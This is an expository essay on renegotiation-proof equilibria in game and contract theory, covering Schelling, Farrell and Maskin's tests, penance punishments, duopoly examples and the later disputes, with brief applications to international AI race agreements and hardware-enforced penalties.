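# Renegotiation-Proofness: Why Commitments That All Parties Can Revise Lose Credibility

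## How the option to forgive weakens a threat

Game theorists and contract theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof, roughly, if the parties will never reach a point where all of them would rather replace its terms than carry them out. The idea matters most for penalties. Many agreements among people, firms and states rely on a penalty for breaking them, and a penalty deters only those who expect to suffer it.

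Suppose two parties have promised each other not to do something. A party that breaks the promise gains 4, but then loses 10 under the agreed penalty. The penalty also makes the victim lose 4, much as a trade embargo hurts the country that imposes it. If the penalty is certain, cheating leaves the cheater with 4 − 10 = −6, so nobody cheats. But once a party has cheated, it keeps the 4 whatever happens next, and cancelling the penalty would spare it a loss of 10 and the victim a loss of 4. If the victim asks for nothing in return, both prefer to cancel. A party that foresees this expects to end up with +4 instead of −6, so it cheats.

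The harm the cheating did to the victim does not affect the second conversation, because it is the same whether or not the penalty is imposed. The cheater also does not need to be sure of forgiveness. The penalty deters only if 10 times its probability exceeds 4, so anyone who puts the chance of forgiveness above 60 percent gains on average by cheating.

In this literature, renegotiation means that the parties agree to change the terms of an agreement after events have begun to unfold. A renegotiation that cancels a penalty already incurred is a waiver. The victim's preferences in the example never change. A firm threat protects the victim before the offence, but once the offence has happened, the threat has failed and carrying it out would only leave the victim worse off.

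### One party's temptation and everyone's

The cheater in the example can escape the penalty in two ways. If the victim has to impose it, the victim can decline and save 4 without needing the cheater's agreement. This is the older problem of credibility, which the economist Thomas Schelling set out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling described threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out either before or after the event, such as massive retaliation against small encroachments, or a costly strike over a few cents of wages. He proposed giving up some freedom of choice in advance, where the other side can see it. The threatener can stake a reputation on carrying out the threat, or hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on doing so. A time lock on a bank vault works similarly, since there is little point in threatening a clerk who cannot open it.

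If an agent of this kind, such as an officer, imposes the penalty in the example unless both parties sign a release, the victim can no longer back down alone. But the parties still save a combined 14 by cancelling the penalty, so they sign the release.

Schelling noticed this too. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. The buyer now cannot go higher, so the seller should give in. But the seller can instead offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party would do better to accept, because the buyer will not pay more than $16,000 while the bet stands, and the third party would otherwise collect nothing. Schelling concluded that once everyone with an interest joins the negotiation, the bargaining range is what it was before the bet.

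The buyer is protected by whatever keeps those people from renegotiating. Schelling suggested making bets with many people, so that gathering them all would be impractical. He also imagined firms that would buy such claims and depend for their business on a reputation for never renegotiating. In both cases, the commitment is only as firm as the obstacles to a joint deal.

A threat can lose credibility in two ways. One party, acting alone, might refuse to carry it out, or all the parties, acting together, might prefer to drop it. The subject here is the threat that no party would refuse to carry out alone but that all of them together would prefer to drop.

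### When the parties will meet again

An obvious reply is that forgiving today invites another offence tomorrow, so it may be worth losing 4 now to keep the threat credible. Schelling himself argued that carrying out a threat can be valuable because it makes later threats believable.

To study this, game theorists use a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice round after round and can base their decisions on everything that has happened so far. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 in the next round counts as 1.8 today. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs from Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). The row player's payoff comes first.

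| | Other cooperates | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Cheat** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. If the game is repeated, they can do better by both following the rule of cooperating until somebody cheats and cheating forever after that. Under this rule, a player who cheats gets 3 once and 0 in every later round, while a player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is better whenever δ is above 1/3, so even fairly impatient players will keep doing it.

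The threat behind this rule also passes the older test of subgame perfection, which requires that no player could gain by changing strategy alone after any history of play. After an offence, a player who expects the other to cheat forever gets 0 by cheating and −1 by cooperating, so has no reason to relent alone. Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965, and it became the usual way to rule out empty threats.

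The test is about single players, though. A strategy's continuation is the play and the payoffs it prescribes from a given point. After an offence, the rule's continuation gives each player 0 in every round, for ever, whereas going back to cooperation would give each of them 2. The endless punishment is therefore Pareto-dominated, meaning that another available outcome is better for everyone involved. Farrell and Maskin thought it implausible that players who can talk would go through with it, because the injured player might well propose that they overlook the offence and carry on cooperating.

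If the players expect that proposal to succeed, a player who cheats now gets 3 in one round and 2 in each later round, while a player who stays honest gets 2 in every round. Cheating gains exactly 1, however patient the players are, because it no longer lowers later payoffs. The prospect of future payoffs was supposed to deter cheating, but it also makes the players want to forgive.

Debraj Ray, an economist who also worked on the problem in the 1980s, gives a smaller example in his lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006), where the loss can be calculated. Two players meet twice. In each meeting they can cooperate closely for 4 each, cooperate loosely for 3 each, or both choose a poor arrangement that gives them 1 each. A player can exploit close cooperation by switching to the loose option alone, which gives that player 5 and the other 0. The loose and poor arrangements are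 both stable because a player who moves away from either one alone gets 0.

The players therefore plan to cooperate closely in the first meeting. In the second, they will cooperate loosely if both behaved and fall back on the poor arrangement if someone did not. Abuse gains a player 1 in the first meeting but loses them 2 in the second, so the plan deters anyone with δ above one half. Counting both meetings equally, each player gets 7.

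Now suppose the players can talk again before the second meeting. After an offence, the plan calls for the poor arrangement, which neither player would abandon alone. But they would agree to abandon it together, because the loose arrangement is just as stable and gives each of them 3. If the second meeting will give each player 3 whatever happened in the first, an offence goes unpunished and close cooperation cannot be sustained. The best the players can then do is cooperate loosely twice, for 6 each. The chance to renegotiate after an offence therefore leaves each player 1 worse off, even though both would gain by taking it once an offence had occurred.

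This argument is somewhat circular. Players forgive because they believe cooperation can resume, but if forgiveness is automatic, cooperation does not hold, and there may be nothing worth resuming. Farrell and Maskin reject the more extreme view that the past, being over, should never affect behaviour, because it would rule out every threat, including those that nobody has a reason to cancel. They allow history to influence which outcome players reach, as long as it does not hold them to one when something better for both is available. Making that precise requires a formal definition of renegotiation-proofness, which compares an equilibrium's continuations with one another.

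The difference between the two tests matters in current work on race agreements, which are agreements among rival AI developers or states to stop or slow the development of more capable AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries in which the response to cheating is to restart the race. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the country that waits gets 0.6. A country that catches its rival in time therefore restarts, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, so Gan counts the threat as credible. The threat is credible when a country acts alone. Both countries would still be better off returning to the pause, but the game does not allow this, because a country that has begun to advance must keep advancing to the end.

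Gan adopts this restriction to keep the game small, and it may be partly realistic, because a pause after a breach could be worth less than the original one to a country that has lost ground or trust. The restriction still makes a large difference. If a caught cheater could expect the pause to resume at its full value, cheating would yield 2.5 when detected and 3.2 when not. Honest restraint would then be as attractive as cheating only if detection were certain.

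### Which penalties and which changes

The argument so far depends on the victim not gaining from the penalty. If the cheater in the opening example instead paid the 10 to the victim, the victim would lose 10 by cancelling the penalty the morning after, and so would refuse. The penalty would still leave the cheater at −6, and the cheater would now expect it to be enforced.

A penalty of this kind, in which the other parties receive what the offender loses, is a transfer penalty. A value-destroying penalty costs the offender more than the others gain. The original penalty in the example is an extreme case, since it destroys 14 and gives nobody anything. A fine of 10 that the parties burn also destroys value. The victim would neither gain nor lose by cancelling it, so a trivial favour from the cheater would be enough to persuade the victim to do so. Such favours are side payments, meaning compensation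 that one party gives another outside the terms of the agreement. Side payments do not undo a pure transfer, because a cheater who owes the victim 10 would never offer more than 10 to escape the debt.

Farrell and Maskin found that punishments that spare the injured player can sustain cooperation in many games, though generally less of it than harsher punishments would if nobody could renegotiate. But the available punishment is often harsh and wasteful. States that fall out, for example, tend to stop cooperating, which hurts both sides. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI agreements in which states only verify one another's compliance. If one state breached such an agreement, the others would likely retaliate partly by ceasing to comply themselves, which would make the world more dangerous for everyone, including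 them.

The strength of the threat also depends on what the parties are free to change. An amendment changes an agreement's rules only for future conduct. Suppose that after an offence the two parties in the example decide that the penalty of 10 is too harsh and set it at 6 from next year. This year's cheater still faces the penalty of 10, which a waiver would have removed. A party that wants to cheat could ask for a convenient amendment first, but it would need the consent of the party it is about to hurt, which could still prevent the harm by refusing.

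Waivers and amendments need to be distinguished carefully when a penalty lasts. If an offence brings a ten-year ban and the parties lift all such bans after two years, they may call this a new rule for the future, but for the offender it is a waiver of eight years. A joint revision right, which lets the parties together change or cancel what an agreement prescribes, covers both waivers and amendments unless the agreement limits it.

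### Penalties that machines carry out

These distinctions matter for race agreements because software, hardware or an AI system would enforce some of the proposed ones without a fresh human decision. Software already enforces small contracts this way. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a system that checks each action of an AI agent against a signed contract and releases the payment once the agent proves the work complete, even if the client no longer wants to pay. For states, Aarne and Petrie discuss AI chips that would not run computations the agreed rules forbid. Automatic execution deals with the older problem of credibility, since no government has to decide to act after a breach. The chips would, however, accept new rules signed by all of the participants, or by some large fraction of them. This is sensible because the first version of any rules for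 such a new technology will contain mistakes. But if the machines also carried out penalties, and the participants could change penalties already incurred, the same signatures could cancel a penalty the day after an offence. A government considering cheating would then have to estimate how likely the others are to sign.

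## Repeated games: which punishments survive renegotiation

A subgame-perfect equilibrium prescribes a continuation after every history, including histories in which somebody has cheated. Farrell and Maskin call the equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these continuations is better for both players than another. If one were, players in the worse continuation would know of a better one that they were already prepared to play, and either of them could propose switching to it.

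The average payoff, the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, is a convenient measure of a continuation. A player who gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2, whatever the discount factor δ.

The rule of cooperating until somebody cheats and cheating forever afterwards fails the test, because an offence lowers both players' average from 2 to 0. Cheating in every round, whatever anyone has done, is a much worse rule, but it passes. Its only continuation gives both players 0, so the agreement contains nothing better for them to switch to. Players can always repeat an equilibrium of the single round regardless of history, so a repeated game always has at least one weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. But the definition is only a minimum requirement. Players may do badly under an agreement that meets it, as long as an offence does not make things worse for both of them.

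### One round of penance

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a player who cheats alone gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. This allows a punishment that benefits the victim. In the round after an offence, the offender cooperates while the victim cheats, so the offender gets −1 and the victim gets 3. Then both go back to cooperating. If the offender cheats during the punishment round, the punishment starts again in the next round.

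The table shows what a player gets from honesty, from cheating followed by penance, and from cheating followed by one refusal.

| | Round of the offence | Next round | Round after that | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never cheats** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Cheats, then does penance** | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Cheats, refuses once, then does penance** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

A player who cheats and then does penance gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, compared with staying honest. The discounted loss is 3δ when the player cheats, so the penance deters cheating if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

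The offender also has to be willing to accept the penance. Refusing for one round raises that round's payoff from −1 to 0 but lowers the next round's from 2 to −1. This is again a gain of 1 now against a loss of 3 in the next round, so the offender accepts if δ ≥ 1/3. Refusing forever yields 0 in every round, while penance followed by cooperation yields −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which is also at least 0 when δ ≥ 1/3. The victim accepts because 3 is the highest payoff in the game.

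Skipping the penance would help the offender but hurt the victim, so the two players would not agree to it. At the start of the penance, the offender's average payoff is 3δ − 1 and the victim's is 3 − δ. With δ = 0.9, these are 1.7 and 2.1, while each player would get 2 if they forgave the offence and cooperated. No continuation of this agreement is better for both players than another, so the agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof.

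The threat of permanent mutual cheating has the same threshold of 1/3, as calculated earlier. The two thresholds are equal because a player who cheats in every round can always secure 0, so no punishment can push the offender's average below that. At δ = 1/3, one round of penance leaves the offender with an average of exactly 0, so no punishment could be harsher. For more patient players, the penance is milder than permanent cheating but still deters them.

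In notes from 1983, Farrell had conjectured that renegotiation in the repeated prisoners' dilemma would leave only the outcome of the single round, in which both players cheat. van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, disproved this by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, using punishments that benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, accepted the correction and noted that mutual cooperation survives at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect, so the option to renegotiate does not hurt the players in this game.

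Penance does not fully compensate the victim. The offence lowered the victim's payoff by 3, from 2 to −1, and the penance gives back only 1. Full compensation is unnecessary because deterrence depends on what the offender loses, and the victim's willingness to go through with the penance depends only on what the victim would lose from that point on by forgiving.

### The general condition

The same two checks, on the offender's willingness to submit and the victim's willingness to forgive, determine what patient players can sustain in other two-player games. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs that players 1 and 2 want from their agreement. Each payoff must be feasible and must exceed the player's floor, which is what the player could secure against an opponent trying to minimize that payoff. If nobody can renegotiate, sufficiently patient players can sustain any such pair, a standard result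 known as the folk theorem.

Renegotiation adds a requirement, which Farrell and Maskin state as their Theorem 1. For each player there must be a pair of actions, one for each side, that can serve as that player's punishment. The pair a¹ for punishing player 1 must satisfy

c₁(a¹) < v₁ and g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂.

Here c₁(a¹) is the most player 1 could get in a round by responding as well as possible to player 2's prescribed action, and g₂(a¹) is what player 2 gets when both play as prescribed. A pair a² for punishing player 2 must satisfy the same conditions with the players' roles swapped. If both pairs exist, players with δ close enough to 1 can sustain v₁ and v₂ in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Conversely, if such an equilibrium sustains v₁ and v₂, then both pairs exist, whatever the discount factor, except that c₁(a¹) may equal v₁.

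The condition on c₁ is needed because the punishment would not deter player 1 if player 1 could get v₁ or more by defying it. The condition on g₂ is needed because, if punishing gave player 2 less than v₂, both players would be worse off than under normal play and would agree to return to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the offender cooperates during the punishment while the victim cheats. This meets both conditions, since normal play gives each player 2, an offender who resists gets at most 0, and the victim gets 3.

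The proof builds the punishment much as the penance above does. After an offence by player 1, the players use a¹ for a fixed number of rounds t and then return to normal play. To choose t, let m be the highest payoff player 1 can get in any single round, and let g₁(a¹) be what player 1 gets in a round of punishment. The number of rounds must satisfy

m + t·g₁(a¹) < (t + 1)·v₁.

The left side is the offender's total payoff from the most tempting offence followed by the whole punishment, and the right side is the total from normal play over the same rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma this becomes 3 − t < 2(t + 1), so one round of punishment is enough. The inequality leaves out discounting, so the theorem applies to players whose δ is close to 1.

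If an offender resists, the punishment restarts from the beginning. The offender's average payoff rises during the punishment as the return to normal play gets closer, so restarting lowers it. If player 2, the victim, fails to punish player 1, player 2 becomes the offender and the players immediately switch to player 2's punishment. This gives player 2 a further reason to punish player 1.

At each stage of player 1's punishment, the players' average payoffs are a mixture of those from a¹ and those from normal play. As the mixture shifts towards normal play, player 1 gains and player 2 loses or stays the same, so they would never both gain by skipping ahead.

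The argument for the converse begins with the continuation that is worst for player 1. It must give player 2 at least v₂, since otherwise both players would prefer the original agreement. Its opening round must also give player 2 at least v₂. If that round gave player 2 less than the continuation as a whole, player 2 would do better in the later rounds and player 1 would do no worse, so, roughly speaking, both would agree to skip it. Because no continuation is worse for player 1, player 1 can be kept from cheating in the opening round only if cheating there is unprofitable. The actions of the opening round therefore meet the theorem's conditions.

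One step in Farrell and Maskin's original proof was wrong. Besides the punishments, the proof has to construct normal play that delivers v₁ and v₂ without ever passing through a stage that is worse for both players than another. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) gives an example in which each player has two actions. One combination pays 2 to each player, the diagonally opposite one pays 4 to the first player and 0 to the second, and the other two pay nothing. Players who randomise independently sometimes end up with a combination that pays nothing, so they cannot average 2.5 and 1 in a single round. They have to vary their play over time, and for some punishments that satisfy the theorem's conditions, the sequence prescribed in the proof does not exist.

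Günther repaired the proof and held that the original conditions were still sufficient. The published correction, by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) under the same title, has slightly stricter conditions. The original theorem allowed both punishers to do exactly as well when punishing as in normal play, but the correction requires at least one of them to do strictly better. This matters only for payoffs that players cannot reach by mixing independently. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma needs no mixing, and each player there gets 3 when punishing instead of 2 in normal play, so the penance result stands.

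### Where renegotiation costs something

The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because the victim can benefit from imposing the harshest possible punishment. In other games, the victim has to choose between hurting the offender and protecting its own payoff. Two competing firms face this choice. They would like to share a monopoly profit, but each is tempted to take more than its share.

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Farrell and Maskin consider a case in which production costs nothing and the price is 2 minus total output. The firms' joint profit is highest, at 1, when they produce 1 unit in total. If they could not renegotiate, they could divide this profit in any way that gave each a positive share, because either firm could threaten to produce 2 units and drive the price to zero. But a firm that carried out this threat would also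 earn nothing, so it would gladly agree to end the punishment.

Suppose instead that the offender has to produce nothing for a while and the victim produces x. The victim earns x(2 − x), and the offender could earn at most (2 − x)²/4 by defying the punishment. Raising x above 1 makes defiance less attractive but also lowers the victim's profit. At x = 4/3, the offender could earn 1/9 by defying and the victim earns 8/9, which add up to the whole collusive profit. A firm whose normal share is smaller than 1/9 cannot be deterred, because the victim would have to produce more than 4/3 to make defiance worth less than that share, and would then earn less from punishing than from normal play.

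So each firm needs more than 1/9 of the collusive profit. An equal split easily meets this condition, because a victim that produces 1 unit earns the full monopoly profit and leaves a defiant offender with at most 1/4, well below the normal share of 1/2. Renegotiation destroys only the very lopsided agreements here, in which one firm has too little profit to lose.

The restriction is tighter in a Bertrand duopoly, where the firms set prices and the cheaper one gets all the customers. With the same costs and demand, a firm that serves the whole market at price p earns p(2 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1 at a price of 1. Suppose the victim punishes the offender by charging a fixed price that earns the victim 0.6 while the offender stays out. The offender can charge slightly less, take every customer and earn almost 0.6. It can always earn almost as much by defying a punishment of this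 kind as the victim earns from it, so deterring the offender would require its normal profit to be larger than the victim's. But the agreement must deter both firms, so each would have to earn more than the other, which is impossible. With fixed prices, the only agreement that survives is one under which neither firm makes a profit.

The victim can do better by choosing its price at random, since the offender then does not know what to undercut. In the best randomisation, which Farrell and Maskin worked out, the victim never charges more than 1 and charges low prices just often enough that the offender cannot earn more than some amount π on average, whatever price it chooses. The victim then earns π(1 − ln π). For π ≈ 0.318 this is about 0.682, and the two amounts again add up to the monopoly profit. Each firm therefore needs a share above roughly 0.318.

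The victim would rather charge 1 every time, so the firms must be able to check that it stuck to the agreed probabilities. Farrell and Maskin assume that players can observe each other's randomisation afterwards, although they say this assumption is not strictly necessary.

The zero-profit result for fixed prices depends on the offender's ability to undercut by an arbitrarily small amount. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, found that if prices move in discrete steps, weak renegotiation-proofness eliminates no relevant subgame-perfect outcome. Theorem 1 shows how this can happen for an equal split. Let prices be multiples of 0.1, and let both firms normally charge 1 and earn 0.5. As a punishment, the victim charges 0.3 and earns 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, slightly more than usual. An offender who undercuts must charge 0.2 or less and earns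 at most 0.36, and one who matches the price gets half of 0.51. Both amounts are below 0.5, so the punishment meets the theorem's conditions without any randomising. With finer steps, undercutting earns nearly as much as normal play, so the firms have to be more patient. Since real prices move in steps, the zero-profit result reflects the mathematics of continuous prices more than how cartels work.

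Renegotiation removes cooperation altogether in one game, Farrell and Maskin's modified version of stone-paper-scissors. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Players who choose at random each win a third of the time. They could avoid ties by taking turns to win, which would give each of them about 1/2 on average. If nobody could renegotiate, patient players could sustain this by threatening to return to random play.

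Punishment is difficult because the punisher has no advantage over the offender. Suppose player 2 is punishing player 1, and let q be the probability of player 2's most likely choice. Player 1 can pick the object that beats that choice and win with probability q. Player 2 wins with probability at most q, because only one object beats any given choice by player 1, and player 2 picks that object with probability at most q. A punishment that gives player 2 at least v₂ therefore lets player 1 get at least v₂ as well, so v₁ is at least v₂. The same reasoning with the players reversed shows that v₂ is at least v₁.

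Every continuation must then give the two players equal payoffs. If two continuations had different values, one would be better for both players, which the definition rules out. So all continuations are worth the same, an offence doesn't change future payoffs, and the players can only play randomly, for a payoff of 1/3 each.

Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, showed that this example depends on its exact payoffs. If the players are patient enough, a slight change in the payoffs restores a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative is better for both players. Evans and Maskin proved that almost all two-player games with finitely many actions have such an equilibrium, and that arbitrarily small changes in the payoffs remove the exceptions. Renegotiation therefore does not generally make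 cooperation impossible, but the result applies only to very patient players. It also guarantees only that some efficient outcome survives, which may not be the division the players would have chosen.

Expert advice is a case where the outcome one party wants most does not survive renegotiation. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker on new problems. In their leading example, a minister cannot dismiss a long-serving official, has no other source of information, and wants somewhat different things from the official. If they could not renegotiate, the minister could threaten never to believe the official again after a lie. The official would then tell the truth, and the minister would use it entirely to the minister's own advantage. But ignoring the official hurts both of them, so after a lie they would both prefer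 to start afresh.

Theorem 1 shows why no other punishment can replace it. While punishing the official, the minister must still do at least as well as in normal times. If normal times are close to the minister's ideal, the punishment must be too, so the minister must still be acting on the official's reports almost exactly as the minister would like. The official then gets more by lying than by telling the truth. The punishment thus fails to hold the official below the normal payoff, and the minister cannot come arbitrarily close to the ideal, however patient the two are. A compromise can survive in which the official tells the truth and the minister leans some way towards the official's preferences.

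How much the minister loses from renegotiation also depends on how far the minister and the official disagree. In the standard model in which the official always wants a higher number than the minister does, a more biased official leaves the minister with less under renegotiation. Without renegotiation, the bias would not affect the best payoff the minister could sustain. To get these results, Kivinen and Kuzmics extended Theorem 1 to games with infinitely many actions. They could use the theorem's original conditions because players in games of this kind can reach every feasible average payoff by mixing independently in a single round, so the flaw in the old proof does not arise.

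### Switching to a different agreement

Weak renegotiation-proofness compares an agreement's possible continuations only with one another. Two players who cheat on each other in every round therefore pass the test, even though both could do better by adopting the penance agreement. If they can talk, it is hard to see why they would consider only the options already in their current agreement.

Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a stricter standard. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Perpetual cheating fails this standard whenever the players are patient enough to sustain the penance agreement. The penance agreement passes because both players would never prefer the same feasible alternative to mutual cooperation or to the round of penance.

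In the Cournot duopoly, the stricter standard raises the minimum share from 1/9 to 1/4. The firms can no longer use a punishment in which the victim produces 4/3 units, because the excess output reduces joint profit and another agreement would give both firms more. The victim has to produce the monopoly output of 1, and an offender who defies the punishment can then earn 1/4.

In the Bertrand duopoly with continuous prices, no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium exists once the firms are patient enough. The punishments rely on random prices, which waste some of the monopoly profit. Both firms would therefore prefer some alternative unless the victim already gets the most that any weakly renegotiation-proof agreement could give it, about 0.682 of the monopoly profit. The offender must then get less than 0.318 because of the waste. But it can earn 0.318 by defying any pattern of prices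 that gives the victim 0.682, so it will not accept the punishment.

The firms could still settle on an agreement, even though for any agreement they consider, there is some point at which both would prefer another that passes the weak test. Farrell and Maskin prefer their strict standard where it can be met, but concede that it may be too demanding. An agreement fails it whenever a better alternative passes the weak test, even if the players would not find that alternative credible. Game theorists have since proposed several other definitions, which either lie between the weak and strict standards or start from different assumptions about what players can agree on.

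### Wasteful punishments that survive

A punishment can destroy a lot of value and still be renegotiation-proof. Farrell and Maskin illustrate this with two firms that can each run a high-profile, low-profile or dirty advertising campaign. If one firm runs a high-profile campaign while its rival runs a low-profile one, the first earns 3 and the rival earns nothing. By taking turns, the two can average about 1.5 each. A dirty campaign achieves nothing unless the rival's campaign is high-profile. It then turns the publicity against the rival, so the dirty advertiser earns 2 and the rival loses 2.

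To punish a firm for breaking their agreement, the firms can have it advertise heavily while the victim runs a dirty campaign. Their joint profit falls from 3 to 0. The offender can avoid its loss by keeping a low profile, but that earns it nothing and restarts the punishment. The victim gets 2, more than it gets from taking turns, so it will not agree to stop. The punishment even meets the strict standard if the firms follow it with a division that gives 1 to the offender and 2 to the victim. No weakly renegotiation-proof agreement can give a firm more than 2, so the victim never has a better one to switch to.

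These examples all assume that the firms or players cannot pay each other. If they can, they may bargain to avoid a wasteful punishment. One round of penance in the prisoner's dilemma costs the offender 3 and benefits the victim by 1, compared with cooperating. Both would be better off if the offender instead paid the victim 1.5 and they resumed cooperating immediately. A player who expects this deal gains 1 from cheating and pays 1.5 a round later, so cheating is unattractive only if δ is at least 2/3, twice the earlier threshold. The threshold falls back towards 1/3 if the victim can bargain for nearly 3, but if the victim settles for little more than 1, the payment deters only players who care about the next round almost as much as the present one.

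Side payments can therefore weaken a particular punishment, but they also let players penalize each other through transfers, which waste nothing. Baliga and Evans (2000) studied repeated games in which players can transfer wealth in each round. If the players have enough wealth and are patient enough, a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium exists. As δ approaches 1, such equilibria come to sustain every efficient division that leaves each player above their floor.

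When cartel members respond to a cheat by starting a price war, the loyal members suffer along with the cheat. Safronov (2025), in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, uses this example to explain why negotiation weakens such threats, and notes that renegotiation has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where players do not need inefficient punishments. Renegotiation rules out punishments that hurt everyone. Two firms that would call off a price war within a week might still enforce a rule that the cheat stops selling for a season while the other has the market to itself.

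## Repeated games: the dispute over what renegotiation can undo

Farrell and Maskin's tests assume that players drop a punishment whenever they believe both could do better. Other game theorists have questioned this assumption, and different punishments survive under their alternatives. The prisoner's dilemma from the previous sections shows the differences. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual cheating gives each 0, while a player who cheats alone gets 3 and leaves the other with −1.

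### Believing an offender again

The case for the assumption starts with how players reach an agreement. A repeated game has many equilibria, some of them very bad, and economists who expect cooperation usually suppose that the players talk beforehand and choose a good one. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who can do this before the game can do it again after someone cheats. They also think the threat of endless cheating is inconsistent. It is meant to make cooperation possible, but players who believe cooperation is possible have no reason to stop believing it because one of them cheated once.

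The offence itself may be such a reason, though. An offender who asks for a waiver is repeating a promise they have just broken. If the victim agrees, the offender also learns that breaking the promise brought no penalty, so the second promise is less credible than the first. The economist Matthew Rabin modelled this suspicion in *Reneging and Renegotiation*, where players are likely to distrust anyone who cheated early in the game. In some games this allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach, because a victim who does not believe the offender sees no gain in forgiving. In other games, distrust rules out efficient outcomes even for very patient players. One reason may be that a punishment such as penance ends with the victim cooperating again, which a distrustful victim would not risk.

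How far an offence should reduce trust depends on why it happened. In the standard model, the players know each other's payoffs and the agreement makes cheating unprofitable, so an offence can only be a mistake, from which the victim learns little. Real victims are often unsure what the other side wants, so an offence is evidence that the offender gains more from cheating than the victim had thought, and renewing the same terms would be naive. Farrell and Maskin's argument is therefore much stronger for mistakes than for deliberate offences.

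### Objections and counter-objections

Bernheim and Ray arrived at the weak test independently in *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games* (1989). They also wanted a stricter test, but a strongly renegotiation-proof agreement does not always exist. Their solution lets players answer an objection with a counter-objection.

One agreement directly dominates another if some continuation of the first is better for both players than some continuation of the second. It dominates the other if a chain of direct dominations leads from the first to the second. Bernheim and Ray call an agreement consistent if it passes the weak test and dominates, in turn, any agreement passing that test that dominates it. A consistent agreement always exists. Farrell and Maskin explain that players tempted to switch may realize that the new agreement is open to the same kind of objection, and so keep the old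 one. They add that this reasoning might not convince anyone, especially if the new agreement is also consistent.

Consistency can require strange behaviour. For some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Bernheim and Ray found that only cyclic play is consistent at intermediate discount factors. Ray uses the example of a lender and a borrower who meet a fixed number of times to show how cycles can arise. If, for illustration, interest is 10 percent and a borrower who defaults suffers a penalty worth 110, the borrower will repay a loan of up to 100. The lender also chooses whether the money goes into a good project, which earns the borrower 60 percent, or a bad one, which earns 5 percent. The lender earns the same interest either way.

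In the last meeting, the loan is 100. In the meeting before, the lender can threaten to insist on the bad project next time if the borrower defaults. This would cost the borrower 55, so the borrower will now repay up to 165, and the loan can be 150. Suppose the bad project can absorb only 120. One meeting earlier, the same threat fails because moving the next loan to the bad project would shrink it from 150 to 120, which would hurt both sides. The loan in that meeting is therefore only 100. The bad project can absorb that amount, so the threat works again in the meeting before. Counting back from the end, the loan alternates between 100 and 150.

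Ray also has doubts about the weak test itself. Players who expect an agreement to govern play from tomorrow can sometimes use it to support better play today than the agreement prescribes, which would give them a reason to abandon an agreement that had passed the test.

### Comparing worst cases

In 1987, David Pearce proposed a test that, unlike the weak test, allows one continuation of an agreement to be worse for both players than another. It rejects an agreement only if one of its continuations is worse for both players than the worst continuation of some other self-enforcing agreement. This makes sense if the good times under an agreement depend on the threat of bad ones. Players who want to escape a punishment then have to find an arrangement that would work without such a harsh threat.

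Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma punish an offence with one round of mutual cheating and then cooperate again. A player who cheats gains 1 and loses 2 in the next round, so the threat deters cheating if δ is at least 1/2. With δ = 0.9, each player's average payoff at the start of the punishment is 1.8. Both would rather skip the punishment and get 2, so the agreement fails the weak test. But it passes Pearce's test if the players do not randomise, because no self-enforcing agreement in this game keeps both players above 1.8 after every history. Pearce found that the payoff players lose by requiring this kind of renegotiation-proofness disappears as they become very patient.

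Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, applied a related idea to symmetric games, in which the players' positions are interchangeable. In an earlier version, they explained that negotiation was hard to model because economists lacked a satisfying theory of bargaining power. Symmetry let them assume that the players have equal power. A player can then object to a low continuation payoff if another self-enforcing agreement never gives any player so little.

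Penance fails this standard. With δ = 0.9, the offender's average payoff when penance begins is 1.7. The offender can object that one round of mutual cheating would also deter offences and would never leave anyone below 1.8. The victim gets 2.1 from penance, but the standard depends only on the lowest payoff that anyone receives. The players therefore end up with a punishment that hurts them both, the kind that Farrell and Maskin rule out.

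The result depends on treating the players as equals right after one of them has broken the agreement. A victim entitled to 2.1 has little reason to settle for 1.8 just because the offender would find that fairer.

### Returning to the original norm

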